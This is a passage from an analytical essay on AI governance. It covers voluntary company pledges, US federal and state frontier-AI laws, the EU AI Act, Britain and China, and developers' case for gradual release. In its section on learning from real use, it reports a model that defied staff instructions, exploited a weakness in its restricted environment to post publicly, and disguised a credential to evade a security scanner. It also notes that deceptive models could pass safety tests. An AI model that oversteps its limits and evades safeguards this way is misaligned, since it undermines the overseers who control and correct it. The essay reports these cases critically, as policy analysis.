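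They don't seem to have learned much from the earlier pledges, though. The accord no longer has a separate clause on protecting model weights, the promise that companies had most visibly failed to show they were keeping. It also drops public reporting and has nothing like the Seoul promise to stop. Wang and colleagues could score the 2023 commitments only because companies disclosed some of what they did, so anyone repeating the exercise for the accord would have less information. All six companies had joined the Seoul commitments, though Nvidia did so only after the summit, and all but xAI had made the 2023 commitments. Yet Amodei called the accord only "a start", as Basu reports, and so did Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

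Trump's adviser David Sacks, by contrast, declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that Sacks considered the job done. People who wanted stricter rules later and people who wanted none could both support the same text, as with old-age insurance in Lindblom's example.

The White House added deadlines in December. Its AI task force expects companies to have their internal safety teams and arrangements with outside evaluators in place by 31 December 2026, and their internal controls and independent review committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse describes these deadlines as binding in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, but notes that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one.

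### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions on international affairs, published ten principles for AI. King Charles III had brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the foundation then developed the text in confidential talks. Ditchley (2026) names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the organisations whose people took part. LaCasse calls the companies signatories, but *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the document has no list of signatories, so it isn't clear that any of them signed.

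Most of the principles are too general to break. They include the ideas that human progress depends on AI, that developers of the most advanced models should be prudent, and that people should share the benefits and burdens fairly. Each comes with practical implications, a few of which are more definite. According to Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), anyone affected by a very serious decision about health, justice, education or security in which AI played a part should be able to appeal to a human. An outsider could check whether a hospital or a court offers that. But the principles have no deadlines and no body to monitor them, and Ditchley did not intend them as a system of regulation.

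The guidelines move back towards the subject of the Bletchley summit by requiring developers to address unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks" (Associated Press, *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, ABC News, 2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to go further and have world leaders ratify a global agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. Thesis9 notes that he has also warned that waiting until then would be too slow.

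### Speed and enforcement

The main argument for soft pledges is that governments can get them quickly. The first seven companies made their commitments to the White House four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, while the European Union's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. Pledges can also cover companies in several countries, which national laws usually can't. The Seoul commitments covered American, Chinese and Emirati companies. Critics can also quote a public promise. Thesis9 argues that if a company that welcomed the Dumfries House Principles later removed every route to a human appeal, the gap between its words and its conduct would be easier to show.

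A pledge can also make a later law easier to introduce, since the largest companies already do what the law would require. The Seoul pledge is the best example, because it spread the safety frameworks on which American states and the European Union later built laws. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees the White House accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but one that leaves questions unanswered.

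Critics reply that a company can break any of these promises with little consequence. The White House announced no means of enforcing the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Duball observes that Trump's list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices and might have treated a broken public pledge as one. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the Dumfries House Principles but told the BBC that companies cannot go on acting as though they alone decide what happens.

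A pledge may delay a law by making it seem less urgent. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes. The 2023 commitments were also a stopgap, by their own terms, and more than three years later Congress has not replaced them. The Seoul promise fared better, probably because each company had to publish a document by a known date. Anyone could see which companies had done so, and lawmakers could read the documents before deciding what to require. An audit requirement would be just as easy to write into law, but if the auditors report only to company boards, lawmakers will find it harder to learn whether the audits worked.

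## Laws and orders: adopted, repealed, delayed and blocked

Courts and regulators can enforce laws, unlike pledges, but laws and orders don't necessarily last longer. A president can cancel a predecessor's order on the first day in office, and a parliament can postpone a legal requirement a few days before it takes effect. Since 2023, American and European politicians have done both to AI rules.

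### Federal orders in the United States

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make frontier developers report to the government. The requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies had to describe the training, their protection of the model weights and the results of their safety tests. The order gave officials no power to stop a release. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalized it.

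Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he described such policies as "barriers to American AI innovation" and told officials to find and undo other measures that followed from the revoked order.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI continued testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers under voluntary agreements with developers. It still has no basis in statute, though a draft bill of June 2026 would have provided one, according to a Roll Call story that ArcaMax republished.

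Trump brought back a form of federal review in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, the voluntary scheme for early access to new models. The order asks for a review before release but requires nothing, whereas Biden had required reports but no review before release. Two months after the order, five Democratic senators complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

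### The campaign against state laws

With no federal statute on frontier models, states began writing their own laws, and Republicans in Washington tried to stop them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Under Ted Cruz's Senate version, governments receiving funds from a $42.5 billion broadband programme would have had to stop enforcing their AI rules, according to Privacy Daily's *Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal* (2025).

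Opponents didn't deny that a single national law could be better. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record (2025), a Democratic senator said that Congress could avoid the problem by passing national legislation, but that he saw no Republican appetite even to start a serious discussion. Cruz and Marsha Blackburn then cut the ban to five years and added exceptions for laws that protect children, artists and workers. The consumer group Public Citizen replied in *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium 'Revision'* (2025) that the new language "fixes nothing". On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the provision (Brown and O'Brien, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, 2025).

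In December 2025 Trump tried again, this time without Congress. He ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it found too burdensome and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. He argued that fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the states' laws stayed in force. By May 2026 six Democratic senators had introduced the GUARDRAILS Act to repeal the order. They accepted that Congress should get AI policy right, but argued that until it does, Washington should not punish states for protecting the public, according to the Office of Sen. Chris Murphy's *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*.

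### What the states passed

In 2024 California's legislature passed a strict AI bill, SB 1047, covering models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down completely, hire outside auditors every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He asked a group of experts to advise on a replacement.

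The expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing California's SB 1047 reported in June 2025, and he signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. Most of the law's duties fall on developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue over $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life. The law protects whistleblowers and sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. It doesn't require audits or prohibit the release of a dangerous model. It keeps the compute threshold that Newsom had criticised in SB 1047, which suggests that the threshold was not the main obstacle.

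SB 53 also addresses the silent revisions that Zhu counted. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, though the law doesn't prevent the developer from weakening its promises.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act is weaker than the one legislators passed in June 2025. The earlier version barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to amend it. The final law drops the ban and caps the fines at $1 million and $3 million. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and takes effect on 1 January 2027 for companies with revenue over $500 million.

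Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, which no state had required before. Less than two years earlier, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a bill that would have required annual audits.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and foreign rules through June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. The main change for companies that already publish safety frameworks is that they must now continue to do so.

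### Bills in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would impose duties on frontier developers and suspend state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's criticism that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. According to ArcaMax, the industry group NetChoice supported the effort in general but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime".

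On 23 July the pair introduced the part on frontier models separately as the FRONTIER Act. It would go well beyond any of the state laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that increase with the size of the developer:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks, and report critical safety incidents.
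- A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, would also publish a safety framework, comply with it and pay for a yearly audit.
- A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending, would also hire a federally licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards were good enough.

The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk as a foreseeable, material chance that the model contributes to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. A verifier who found such a risk imminent would have 72 hours to refer the model to the commerce secretary, who could suspend its development, release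 or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90. The secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding.

Fines for most violations would be up to $1 million a day. A large developer that went a month without publishing its framework could owe $30 million, compared with at most $1 million for a single violation in California.

In return, states could no longer impose new requirements on developers to be transparent about catastrophic risk, undergo audits or report incidents. Trahan's office cites the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets. States would keep their general laws, their rules on how people use AI and their protections for children.

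The Institute for Security and Technology warned in a marked-up copy of OpenAI's June blueprint that federal preemption could remove state law before anyone had built the tests and trained the assessors to replace it. The FRONTIER bill gives officials 180 days to write the main rules. If the ban on state duties applied from the first day, developers could spend at least six months under neither the state duties nor the main federal rules.

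The bill has made little progress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced and lists no action since. In *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, Kelley (2026) reported that after OpenAI's models broke into the AI repository Hugging Face, one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and to add rules on containing models. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported that by mid-September, none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committees over the summer had reached the House floor.

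The Senate stopped two other bills in September. On the 16th, the Republican John Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, which would create a "kill switch" for AI (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Under that procedure, a bill moves forward without a vote unless a senator objects, and Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (Bolt, 2026), an article that sides with Paul, reports that he cited risks and the need for a better understanding of AI regulation. A similar House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the government quickly order a company to turn off an AI system that threatened the public.

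A Republican objection also stopped a bill by the Democrat Mark Warner to create an AI safety board, but Warner said he would keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). An earlier Warner bill, published in July, would have set up a similar board and provided for tests before public release (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). It defined frontier models by how dangerous their capabilities were rather than by a threshold of computing power, and so avoided the weakness Newsom had seen in SB 1047.

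One objection is enough to defeat unanimous consent, so neither episode shows that most senators opposed the bills. The leadership could have scheduled a vote, but there was no agreed text to vote on. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that in late September it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November elections. Trump also remained opposed to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

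Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. It is looser than the FRONTIER Act in two important ways. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government would have to persuade a court that a catastrophe was imminent before it could block a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary block a model first and defend the order afterwards. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws. After safety advocates protested, the company said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, The Next Web reported.

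Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks Democratic control could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, covers far more than any American law. Since August 2025 companies that supply general-purpose models have had to document them, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a policy on copyright. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, carries "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents.

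The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter contains much the same requirements as companies' own safety frameworks, including risk thresholds set in advance. Most leading Western developers signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that they do.

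The EU postponed duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants or controls a medical device. Most were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline, and moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It left the duties for general-purpose models in place and added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on apps that create fake nude images of people and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

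In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive to help people harmed by AI sue for compensation, because it saw no prospect of agreement among governments and parliamentarians.

### Britain and China

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's plans for new laws, repeated the idea more cautiously. Parliament has not passed such a law. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay in step with the Trump administration.

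In the same month, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team to study the criminal use of AI. Its work on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control continued. The British institute is well regarded for its testing, but it still depends on developers for access to their models.

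China had binding rules before any of these governments. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before the public can use them. Regulators softened the April 2023 draft after consultation. The draft made providers responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data, while the final version requires them to take effective steps to improve the data and exempts models that the public can't use. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

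These rules mostly govern what chatbots tell people and do little about models that could help someone build a weapon. A general AI law would have been the natural place to address that risk. The State Council, China's cabinet, included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025.

On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of them in advance. The ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse, but the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases, and a dangerous open model would be the hardest to control.

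### A ledger of the record

The table below sorts the main acts by comparing the rules in force before and after each one. A strengthening created a duty for the makers or suppliers of AI, or gave a government new means of examining their products. A weakening removed or narrowed such a duty or power, or directed officials to attack one. A delay postponed a duty or a promised law, and a block stopped a proposal before it took effect. An act's title and the motives behind it don't affect its category. The Digital Omnibus has two rows because it did two separate things. The table leaves out pending bills, voluntary accords and decisions about single models, such as the 2026 order suspending a released one.

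| Date | Place | Act | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | China | Interim Measures for generative AI | Strengthening |
| October 2023 | US federal | Executive Order 14110 | Strengthening |
| November 2023 | Britain | AI Safety Institute | Strengthening |
| November 2023 | US federal | AI Safety Institute | Strengthening |
| June 2024 | EU | AI Act | Strengthening |
| From July 2024 | Britain | Promised frontier AI bill does not appear | Delay |
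| September 2024 | California | Veto of SB 1047 | Block |
| January 2025 | US federal | Revocation of Order 14110 | Weakening |
| February 2025 | Britain | Institute renamed, remit narrowed | Weakening |
| February 2025 | EU | Withdrawal of the liability directive | Block |
| March 2025 | China | Labelling rules | Strengthening |
| May 2025 | China | General AI law dropped from the annual plan | Delay |
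| June 2025 | US federal | Institute renamed, remit narrowed | Weakening |
| July 2025 | US federal | Senate strikes the ban on state laws | Block (of a weakening) |
| September 2025 | California | SB 53 | Strengthening |
| December 2025 | US federal | Order against state AI laws | Weakening |
| December 2025 | New York | RAISE Act | Strengthening |
| June 2026 | US federal | Order 14409, voluntary review | Strengthening |
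| July 2026 | Illinois | SB 315 | Strengthening |
| July 2026 | EU | High-risk duties postponed | Delay |
| July 2026 | EU | Ban on "nudification" apps | Strengthening |
| September 2026 | US federal | Kennedy's bill | Block |
| September 2026 | US federal | Warner's bill | Block |
| October 2026 | China | Export registration and draft controls | Strengthening |

Of the 24 entries, 12 record a strengthening, 4 a weakening, 3 a delay and 5 a block, though one of the blocks protected existing rules. The totals are only a rough guide because they count the whole AI Act the same as a change to an institute's name and remit. The classification of the two renamings is also debatable, since both institutes kept their most important work.

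The pattern is clearer by place, with American regulation mainly shifting from federal to state level. All four weakenings date from 2025, and three came from the Trump administration. In 2023 the federal government required frontier developers to report on their models, and now it only invites them to cooperate. Over the same period, three large states passed frontier laws. California's had at least one provision that was the first of its kind, and the other two each had at least one provision stricter than anything in earlier laws. Elsewhere the rules have accumulated slowly, with some delays, and Britain has added none that bind frontier developers.

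### Reasons for repeal and delay

Officials who repealed or opposed rules mostly cited innovation and cost. Companies do face a burden if every state defines an incident differently or sets its own deadline. Trump argued in his December 2025 order that such differences burden start-ups, but this hardly applies to the frontier laws, because the main duties in California and New York begin at $500 million of revenue. Hochul's amendments also brought New York's law much closer to California's. The argument is stronger against broader state laws, such as Colorado's rules on algorithmic discrimination, which Trump also criticised in the order.

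The EU's main reason for delay was that the technical standards were not ready. Companies were supposed to use these standards to work out what the high-risk duties meant in practice, but the European bodies writing them had fallen well behind. It would be hard to defend fining a hospital supplier for failing to meet unfinished standards. Campaigners such as European Digital Rights saw the wider package as a major retreat from protections that people had already won. The postponement also leaves applicants rejected by hiring software without the safeguards the Act promised for another 16 months. Parliament and the member states partly addressed this objection by insisting on fixed dates for the duties to begin, whereas the Commission had wanted to tie the start to the arrival of the standards.

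Few of these changes were corrections in Lindblom's sense. Trump revoked Biden's order before the Commerce Department had finished the reporting rule, so nobody had seen how the full system would work. The EU learned that its timetable was unrealistic but could not yet learn anything from the duties themselves. California came closer when Newsom vetoed one bill, took advice and signed a narrower one. Illinois then restored the audits that California had left out. The FRONTIER Act would extend yearly audits nationwide, but it would also stop states from trying anything stricter on the same subjects.

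## The developers' case for gradual release

The leading developers were defending gradual release before most of these laws existed. In this approach, which they usually call iterative deployment, a developer releases successively stronger models so that it and society can learn from each before the next. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published their reasoning between 2023 and 2025. Their combined argument is that real use reveals faults that laboratory testing misses, that society needs time to adapt to each advance, that many small steps are safer than one large one, and that a careful company at the frontier can raise the standards of the others.

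### Learning from real use

OpenAI set out its plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). It said that most expert predictions in any new field turn out wrong, so it wanted to release weaker systems first and learn from them in "a tight feedback loop". Developers would then face as few situations as possible in which they had only one chance to get things right.

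Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the Council on Foreign Relations' CEO Speaker Series in 2025 that researchers and government institutes can test a model, but nobody truly knows what it can do until a million people have it. He hoped that if someone might do something evil with "model six", early signs would show up in "model five".

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) describes an approach very close to Lindblom's branch method. The company moves forward by "taking incremental steps" and measures as it goes, instead of "working backward from hypothetical end states". In doing so, it also refuses to supply the kind of endgame that Convergence Analysis asks for.

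OpenAI's best example comes from *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes limited, monitored use by some of its staff of an unreleased model that could work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model entered a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on a public website. The model was running in a restricted environment, and earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness and then posted its entry. On another task, it disguised a credential to get past a security scanner and said openly that it was doing so for that reason.

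OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and built a monitor that examines a whole session instead of single actions and can interrupt it. It then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the missed actions to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

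This was a correction in Lindblom's sense, since the company changed its safeguards after seeing the old ones fail. But OpenAI found the fault during internal use, so the case supports staged access much better than it supports selling a model to everyone. The company also judged for itself whether the repair worked. OpenAI quickly closed the contest entry, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in record-setting entries, one of them by an Anthropic model. This did no harm, but a dangerous method could have spread in the same way.

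### Small steps and time to adapt

OpenAI argued in 2023 that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand AI, adjust the economy and write regulation "while the stakes are relatively low". In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company also wrote that many of its people thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. If developers waited while the world's stock of chips grew, they could scale up the first AGI very quickly once they had it. Starting earlier would leave less of this spare computing power, known as a compute overhang.

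That reasoning works only if early models don't lead to more chips. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the cost of a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, yet spending on models was rising about tenfold because of economic demand for smarter ones. Successful early products help pay for the next round of computing power, so an early start may speed up the later stages it was meant to slow. OpenAI expected the final stages to go quickly.

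By 2025 OpenAI argued for gradual release on the grounds that AI develops continuously. It wrote that it had initially held back its GPT-2 model over fears of misuse because it then imagined AGI as a sudden moment. It now saw AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and said that in such a world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. He thought the new account inclined OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI originally described its earlier caution as "disproportionate" to the apparent power of the systems, in wording quoted by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. On its page, OpenAI now describes the caution as "outsized" and presents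 it as a source of safety lessons.

Brundage's objection matters because evidence about dangerous abilities is rarely incontrovertible. Anthropic found in 2026 that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't establish that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. A developer will nearly always release if it must prove danger before holding back, though it may often have to wait if it must prove safety instead.

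### DeepMind's assumptions

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's approach in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. For many risks they favour "observe and mitigate", in which a developer releases a technology in stages, watches for problems and then tightens the safeguards. They argue that rules written too early can do more harm than good, and cite the deregulation of airlines, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe.

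However, they think this method is insufficient for severe harms, meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity. Scientists on the Manhattan Project couldn't test by experiment whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They had to rule it out by calculation first. So one of the leading developers accepts that trial and error isn't enough for the harms that matter most. It relies instead on foresight, which in turn depends on five assumptions:

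1. Developers will keep building frontier AI with roughly the current methods.
2. AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level.
3. Nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible.
4. AI systems that do research may speed up progress in a feedback loop.
5. General abilities rise fairly smoothly as computing power, data and research effort increase.

The last of these, which Shah and colleagues call approximate continuity, lets a developer test its methods as it goes and prepare only for the next few generations of models. Surprises are tolerable as long as they are not too large, too frequent or too general. For example, a model shouldn't go from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in one step, and a sudden gain should be confined to a narrow skill. The persistence of OpenAI's long-running model is a difficult case for this assumption because, although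 it was a single change, it affected many kinds of long task, and the company's existing tests had missed its consequences.

Progress that is smooth relative to computing power and research effort can still be abrupt by the calendar. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified growth model, in which *A* is the efficiency of AI software and *I* is the research effort that goes into improving it:

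(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* = θ × *A*^(−β) × *I*^λ

Here β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find, λ is how much extra effort helps, and θ is a constant. Suppose AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips take over all the research. Research effort then grows in proportion to *A*, and if λ/β is greater than 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. For illustration, if β = 1 and λ = 1.5, each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the second takes about 8.5 and the third 6, and in theory the infinite series of doublings would take about 41 months.

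Something would break down well before then. The model overestimates the speed of progress by leaving out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, and underestimates it by leaving out growth in the number of chips. The evidence on the ratio is also inconclusive. The best data come from computer chess, where an earlier study estimated the ratio at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The median estimates for several other kinds of software were above 1, but not by a statistically significant amount. Shah and colleagues conclude only that runaway growth is plausible enough to plan for.

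The developers would have AI speed up safety research as well, so that preparation keeps pace with ability. This might work inside a company, but it does much less for legislatures, courts and schools, which would still have the same few months to adapt. The developers' continuity assumption could therefore hold even if society did not get the time OpenAI promised. Some acceleration has already begun. Anthropic is developing its systems twice as quickly as it did last year, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

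### The race to the top

Anthropic had a different reason for working at the frontier. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), it argued that some of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It added that if future models turned out to be very dangerous, somebody would need access to large models to show it, and that too much caution would leave the most safety-minded researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

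This argument supports training powerful models, but only indirectly supports releasing them. Anthropic initially treated the two as separate decisions. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, but released it only after the best publicly available models had come closer to its capabilities.

The idea of a race to the top is that a company with good safeguards puts competitive pressure on its rivals to match them, and governments may then write those safeguards into law. In February 2026, Anthropic judged the results mixed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months, and some companies had built filters like Anthropic's to block requests about biological weapons. But Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a capability threshold would persuade others that the danger was real, and it mostly hadn't.

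It isn't clear how much of the convergence Anthropic caused. *Two Anthropics* (2026), an analysis of the company's business and mission, points out that shared regulatory pressure could also explain it. The dates don't resolve the question, because Britain was asking companies for such frameworks in the same autumn that Anthropic published its policy. Anthropic could also lead rivals to weaken their commitments, and GovAI worried that they would use its 2026 revision as an excuse to do so.

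Amodei still defends the idea. In October 2026 he said that Anthropic had held its Mythos model back for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control (Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*). His defense reflects his view, which he wrote about in November, that the risk of disaster from AI depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it.

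Not all critics deny that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) said he was unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you could do it more safely than the competition. But he was confident that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributed the disagreement to how hard the problem is. He thought Anthropic could probably manage it if safety mainly requires good operations and people who care, but being the best of the available companies may not help much if the problem goes well beyond that.

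### Conditions for stopping

The developers' texts differ a good deal on warning time, correctability and coordination.

| Text | Warning time | Correctability | Coordination | Condition for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Gradual change gives society time, but the final stages may be fast | Learn from weaker systems to avoid having a single chance | Developers may need to slow down together at critical points | A shift in the balance of benefits and harms would change release plans |
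| OpenAI, 2025 | Each system teaches lessons about the next; act before harm occurs | Keep the ability to intervene and shut systems down; some losses could be irrecoverable | Shared research and standards; no joint slowdown | Unacceptable risk would lead to restricted access |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Signs of the worst cases "may be sudden and hard to spot" | Iterative research; little about undoing a release | Sound the alarm so that institutions can act together | Strong evidence that safety is unattainable, or nearly so |
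| Shah and colleagues, 2025 | Foresight works if progress is smooth, but calendar time may be short | Trial and error is not enough for severe harms | One careless rival can make restraint ineffective; governance is outside the paper's scope | Dangerous abilities call for safeguards, not a general halt |

Anthropic came closest to describing when development should stop. It distinguished optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. In a pessimistic scenario, where safety is essentially an unsolvable problem, it said it would try to prove this and help prevent dangerous AI. In a nearly pessimistic one, it might support halting progress while research continued. It also said it should always act as though it might be in a pessimistic or nearly pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence that it was not. But a model that is good at deception could pass very hard tests, so a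 pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very late.

None of these conditions contains a number or a date that an outsider could check. The companies left specific thresholds to their safety frameworks, and have since rewritten them. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander mocked this kind of promise by imagining a statement in which ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, which in 2023 also called for independent audits and public standards on when to stop a training run. But a company that makes such a promise still decides for itself when to act on it.

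### Whether releases speed up competition

The developers' own accounts suggest that releases speed up the race. In 2023 OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible harms of deployment. Amodei said that Anthropic delayed the first Claude by about six months, partly because it did not want to start one. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and the race started anyway. By Amodei's account, the delay had real commercial costs for Anthropic.

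A defender of gradual release can argue that if another company will release a similar model within months, holding back gains little time and gives up whatever the careful company would have learned. But every developer can reason this way about the others, so each release is a small, defensible step even though nobody has chosen how quickly the steps follow one another. Learning from each release requires some pause before the next, and the companies' published argument includes no way to secure one without coordination.

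### Models that stay inside the company

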